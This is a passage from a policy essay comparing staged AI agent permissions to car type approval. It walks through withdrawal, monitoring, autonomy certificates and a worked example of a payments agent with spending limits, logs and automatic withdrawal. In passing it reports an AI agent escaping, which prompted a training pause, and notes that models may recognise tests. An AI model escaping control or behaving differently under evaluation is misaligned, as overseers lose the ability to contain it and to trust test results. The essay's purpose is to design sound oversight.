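In one respect, widening permissions in steps suits AI better than it suits cars. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, but a carmaker can't do that with cars in private hands, and the 1958 Agreement makes withdrawal slow for governments too.

But a quick switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, whereas Anthropic identified the January case only in August. Detection and response together have to take less time than the harm. A mistaken refund may do no damage for weeks, and the company can often get the money back, but an agent that publishes private files does the damage before anyone checks the log.

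Some steps can't be undone, such as releasing model weights that thousands of people then download. Pausing training doesn't erase what developers already know, and Stein-Perlman warns that companies would keep improving their methods under a limit on capability, so progress could jump as soon as someone lifted the limit or stole the methods.

Reversal also costs the developer money. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent had escaped, "at a real competitive cost". A company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to interpret ambiguous signs as harmless. The ALKS procedure also favours keeping a permission, since whoever wants to narrow it has to prove that it is unsafe. It would be better if the permission expired unless somebody renewed it. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends repeated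 authorisation of this kind, along with staged deployment and live monitoring, because tests before release can no longer be the main safeguard.

### Steps that developers and users already take

AI companies already widen access in stages, mostly on their own authority. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, remained available by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

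This resembles the ALKS amendment in an important way, because WP.29 allowed a higher speed only with a better fallback and Anthropic opened the model to the public only with additional safeguards. But Anthropic let more people use the model without expanding what the model may do, and it both proposed the change and approved it. The two months between the steps were also too short for anyone outside the company to set conditions and check that they were met.

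Users widen permissions too, usually without any procedure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every action beforehand and started watching for problems instead.

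Each of these users extended a permission based on experience, which the governments that voted for 130 km/h did not have. But that experience may come from a different kind of work. Someone who has watched an agent fix a hundred small bugs knows little about how it will handle a customer database, and no rule requires the user to consider the difference.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes such a rule in the form of autonomy certificates. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only monitor the agent and stop it in an emergency. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may work, given its technical specification and its environment. The developer would have to justify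 that level, much as a manufacturer writes a safety case.

The certificate corresponds fairly closely to a type approval, and the environment to the operational design domain. But the levels describe how an agent is supervised, not how much harm its mistakes could do. An agent that tidies a folder and one that pays suppliers could both work at the approver level, although carelessly approving a payment does far more harm. The second agent's certificate would also need to limit how much it can pay.

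### A payments agent

Suppose a company receives 1,500 invoices a month. Its agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and drafts a payment, which an employee then approves. The company wants to let the agent make small payments by itself. It could write the permission as follows.

| Part of the permission | Rule |
|---|---|
| Limit | €500 per payment, €1,000 per supplier per week and €5,000 per day in total, only to bank accounts that have been on file unchanged for 30 days |
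| Entry conditions | The current version has drafted 3,000 payments in a row without a wrong account or amount, and has stopped all 200 fake invoices that auditors slipped in |
| Fallback | If the invoice is over the limit, the agent is unsure or a check fails, the payment stays a draft and an employee gets a message |
| Log | Every invoice, payment and refusal, with the reason, the software version and running totals, in a place where the agent can't edit it |
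| Withdrawal | The agent goes back to drafting after one payment to a wrong account, two wrong amounts in a batch of 1,000, a gap in the log or an unapproved change to its software; the permission ends after six months unless the finance director renews it |

The bank or the payment software enforces the limit, so it holds even if the agent misbehaves. The weekly limit per supplier stops anyone from splitting a €2,000 invoice into four payments of €500. If employees check each day's payments by the end of the next day, at most two days' payments, or €10,000, can go wrong before somebody notices. Before it grants the permission, the company can decide whether it could bear that loss.

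The entry conditions take two months to meet. The 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 drafts without an error, and the share of fakes that get through below 1.5 per cent after 200 fakes without a miss. The fakes are necessary because real fraud is rare, and because employees who approve hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them. Approval without reading is not evidence that a draft was correct, so a second employee should check a random sample.

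An AI system that makes payments has a much easier fallback than a car. If a car's driver doesn't respond, the car has to find a safe place to stop among other traffic. The payment system can hold a payment until Monday, which at worst incurs a late fee.

The withdrawal rule has to remove the permission from an unreliable agent, but rarely from a reliable one that has had bad luck. An agent that gets one amount in 5,000 wrong would make two or more such errors in about 2 per cent of its batches of 1,000. An agent that gets one in 500 wrong would do so in nearly 60 per cent of them. Withdrawal is automatic, so nobody has to prove that the agent is unsafe or win a vote. To regain the permission, the agent has to meet the entry conditions again. When the developer releases a new model, the company can test it on the stored invoices and a fresh set of fakes in hours instead of months.

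Raising the limit to €5,000 would be a better-informed step than going from 60 to 130 km/h. The company would already have a record of how the agent handles larger invoices, because employees would have kept approving its drafts for them. An ALKS limited to 60 km/h produced no comparable record of what it would do at 130 km/h.

Even so, part of the risk appears only once the permission is in force. Fraudsters who learn that nobody looks at payments under €500 will send invoices for €480. The company can't learn how often this will happen from the earlier stage's drafts or from old invoices. It should start with a lower daily total than it can afford, keep slipping in its own fake invoices after the launch, and raise the total only once it has seen what new kinds of fraud appear.

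### Where the premises hold

The payments agent meets the premises because its actions are few and countable, its owner controls the software and the log, and a mistake costs a limited sum. Agents that issue refunds, book appointments or order spare parts have much the same features. A coding agent confined to one project does too, if a person reviews its changes before they reach customers and the company can restore the previous version. A company could copy the ALKS method for all of these agents, and improve on it by requiring results from the narrower stage before widening an agent's permissions.

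An agent with a general web browser is a much less suitable case. Its permission has no natural unit, a new website can put it in a situation nobody has tested, and its mistakes may affect people who never agreed to the arrangement. Its operator would first have to narrow the task to something countable, such as purchases from twenty named shops. A person would have to approve each action outside that list.

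Medical advice lies somewhere in between. A hospital can limit an agent to renewing certain prescriptions, keep the software fixed and check every decision for the first few months. But the harm from a wrong dose may show only much later, or look like the illness, so the hospital would have to wait longer between steps even if the agent had already made many decisions.

The premises fit the capability of frontier models worst. Perplexity can be measured, but it leaves out much of what a model can do, and nobody can calculate what a further reduction in perplexity will make possible. The models may recognise the tests, no authority yet has the power to refuse the next step, and the technology may advance faster than any committee can respond. Governments may still want limits on training, because even a crude limit can give them more time. They would have to justify it as a precaution, since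 they could not claim that evidence from the previous step had shown the next one to be safe.
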